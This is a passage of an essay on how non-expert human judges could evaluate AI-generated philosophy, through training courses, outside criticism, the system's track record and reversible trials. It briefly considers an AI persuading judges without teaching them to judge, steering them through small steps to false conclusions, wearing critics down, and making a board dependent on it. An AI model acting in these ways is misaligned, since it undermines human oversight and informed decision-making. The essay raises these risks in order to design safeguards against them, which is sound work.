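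If anti-realism is true, the standard is the human judges' own, but it still seems hard to apply. Bentham's Bulldog, who leans towards realism, seems too optimistic in arguing that anti-realism would make the problem easier for AI because one can verify what people would care about under certain conditions. Nobody can run the years of reflection and look at the result, and the result may depend on how the reflection goes. Even trained philosophers judge moral cases differently depending on the order they read them in. Carlsmith imagines a powerful system that can predict that a person will give different answers depending on how it explains a problem. Asking her isn't enough to find out what she really thinks, because the system's choice of explanation determines her answer. People with different starting points may also reach different conclusions through reflection, and then someone has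 to decide whose reflection counts.

If, as moral realists hold, moral truths don't depend on what anyone believes, everyone on the officer's panel could understand the new theory perfectly, reflect on it for years and still be wrong to reject it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different AI systems and looking for questions on which they agree, but similar training could lead them all to the same mistake.

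The two views therefore differ on what a rejection means once the judges have understood everything and finished reflecting. For an anti-realist of this kind, their rejection then settles the matter, at least for them, while for a realist it is only strong evidence. After a month, the officer's panel is still far from that point, so under either view its members have to find out whether they are rejecting the theory or only their misunderstanding of it.

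### Teaching the judges

When no competent judge exists, it may be possible to train one. Near the end of Plato's passage, Socrates suggests that someone who understands what knowledge is may learn other subjects more easily, and will then be better at questioning people about the subjects he has learnt.

The system could teach the philosophers its theory in small steps:

1. It explains one new idea, using ordinary examples.
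2. A philosopher restates the idea and applies it to a case the system hasn't discussed.
3. She then reads several possible next steps, some of which a colleague further along in the course has made false, and says which ones don't follow.
4. She goes on only if she catches most of the false ones.

Training of this kind would be slow, but people already spend about ten years learning to judge work at the edge of a field. Maps of the subject could shorten the training. In a 2024 pilot described in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl used GPT-4o to extract 6,059 positions from 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI, then drew a map that grouped papers defending or rejecting similar positions. He suggests such maps could connect AI-made philosophy with human readers. If a philosopher could see which familiar positions are closest to the new theory, they would know what to study first.

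The danger is that the judges are persuaded without learning to judge. Small steps make an argument easier to follow, but also make it easier to lead someone to a false conclusion without her noticing. Including false steps in the exercise helps, since a judge who accepts them as readily as the true ones hasn't learnt to judge. But this doesn't protect her from a mistake in the starting ideas.

A better test would use two groups of philosophers and two copies of the system. One copy teaches its group the new theory, and the other teaches an equally detailed theory with the opposite conclusion. If 80% of the first group and 75% of the second accept what they were taught, the results mostly reflect the teacher's persuasiveness. If one theory is accepted by 80% of its group and the other by only 20%, there is some reason to trust the more widely accepted one. The groups should then swap theories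 so that each hears both cases.

Some work may be so far beyond people that no course, however long, could teach them to understand it. An AI's theory might depend on ideas that no human mind can hold at once, and any version it could teach people would then have to leave out whatever made the theory right.

### Waiting for criticism

The officer could wait to act on the report until other people have tried to find flaws in it. In mathematics this worked within a day, but it took more than twenty years for Bertrand Russell to bring Frege's logic to a wide audience.

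How much she learns from waiting depends on whether the critics can find the faults. If a report contains a serious error and each of 50 careful readers has a 5% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one will is 92%. If none does, her confidence that the report is free of serious error should rise from 50% to about 93%. But if the report is so difficult that each reader has only a 0.5% chance, all 50 will probably miss the error, and their silence should raise her confidence to only 56%.

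Philosophers soon raise objections even to sound arguments, so someone judging the theory would have to watch what happens to those objections. It's a good sign if critics keep dropping old ones after studying the replies, and a bad sign if the theory's defenders keep changing its claims. Neither sign is reliable if the AI system writes most of the replies.

Critics also need access to the work and a reason to spend time on it. OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical framework. But Hindustan Times reported in November that the company was keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders couldn't check it for errors. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI plans to pay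 for workshops and conferences on understanding the results it did publish. Philosophy would need similar funding, because few people will volunteer to spend a year on one sixty-page report when AI systems can produce thousands.

Waiting costs something too. If the report is right about pandemics, a ten-year delay could be a disaster.

### Relying on the source's record

If nobody can judge the work, the officer may have to judge the system instead. Bentham's Bulldog describes an extreme version of this idea, a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several extremely capable systems to reason in different ways. One might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, another to simple general theories. The developers would find out which system did best on questions with checkable answers, then trust its answers to the questions they couldn't check.

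Success on checkable questions may not carry over to the rest. A preference for simple theories, for example, may help in science but would be a weakness in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this but argues that the plan gets about as close to the right answers as people can get. He may be right, but the best available method can still be too unreliable for a decision that can't be undone. The plan would be useful even if it didn't identify a best way of reasoning. If three ways of reasoning did equally well on the checkable questions but disagreed about people who never exist, the officer would know that their record can't settle her question.

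She might learn more from a record of rejected work. Each time a panel rejected one of the system's arguments, some panel members would keep studying it for a year and then report again. If they found a definite error in 15 of 20 such arguments, the next rejection would probably be right. If they changed their minds about 12 of the 20, the panel should be much slower to trust its first reaction. The members shouldn't discuss the arguments with the system during the year, or the record might only show how well the system wears people down.

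### Acting so that mistakes can be undone

None of these methods gives the officer a competent judge this year. She can still choose actions that the foundation could reverse if a better judge became available.

But a trial helps only if she learns whether the new theory is right before it ends. Suppose the plan does 30 units of good a year if the theory is right and 40 units of harm a year if it's wrong, with even chances of each. Committing the foundation for twenty years then has an expected value of −100 units. If she tries the plan for two years and knows by then whether the theory is right, she can continue only if it is, and the expected value is +260. If she learns nothing and stops after two years, it is −10, slightly worse than never starting. She can't learn whether the theory is right from results in the districts, so the foundation should pay people to study and attack it while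 the trial runs, or she still won't know when the trial ends.

Rejecting the plan isn't always safe either. If the plan is right about a coming pandemic, building the warning system after the outbreak would be too late.

People can also easily lose the ability to reverse a decision without meaning to. If the board follows the system's advice for ten years, the people who used to choose its grants will leave, and nobody will remember how they did it. The trustees could still formally cancel the arrangement, but they would depend on the system to choose grants.

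The same question comes up for whole societies. Forethought's interview with Bentham's Bulldog covers whether people who hand important decisions to AI should keep the power to take them back, or bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. Binding oneself makes sense for someone who knows that her judgment will get worse, as Odysseus knew his would when he heard the Sirens. A board that bound itself to the new system would be relying on the judgment it doubts, because its trustees, who are novices, would first have to decide that the system deserved that commitment.
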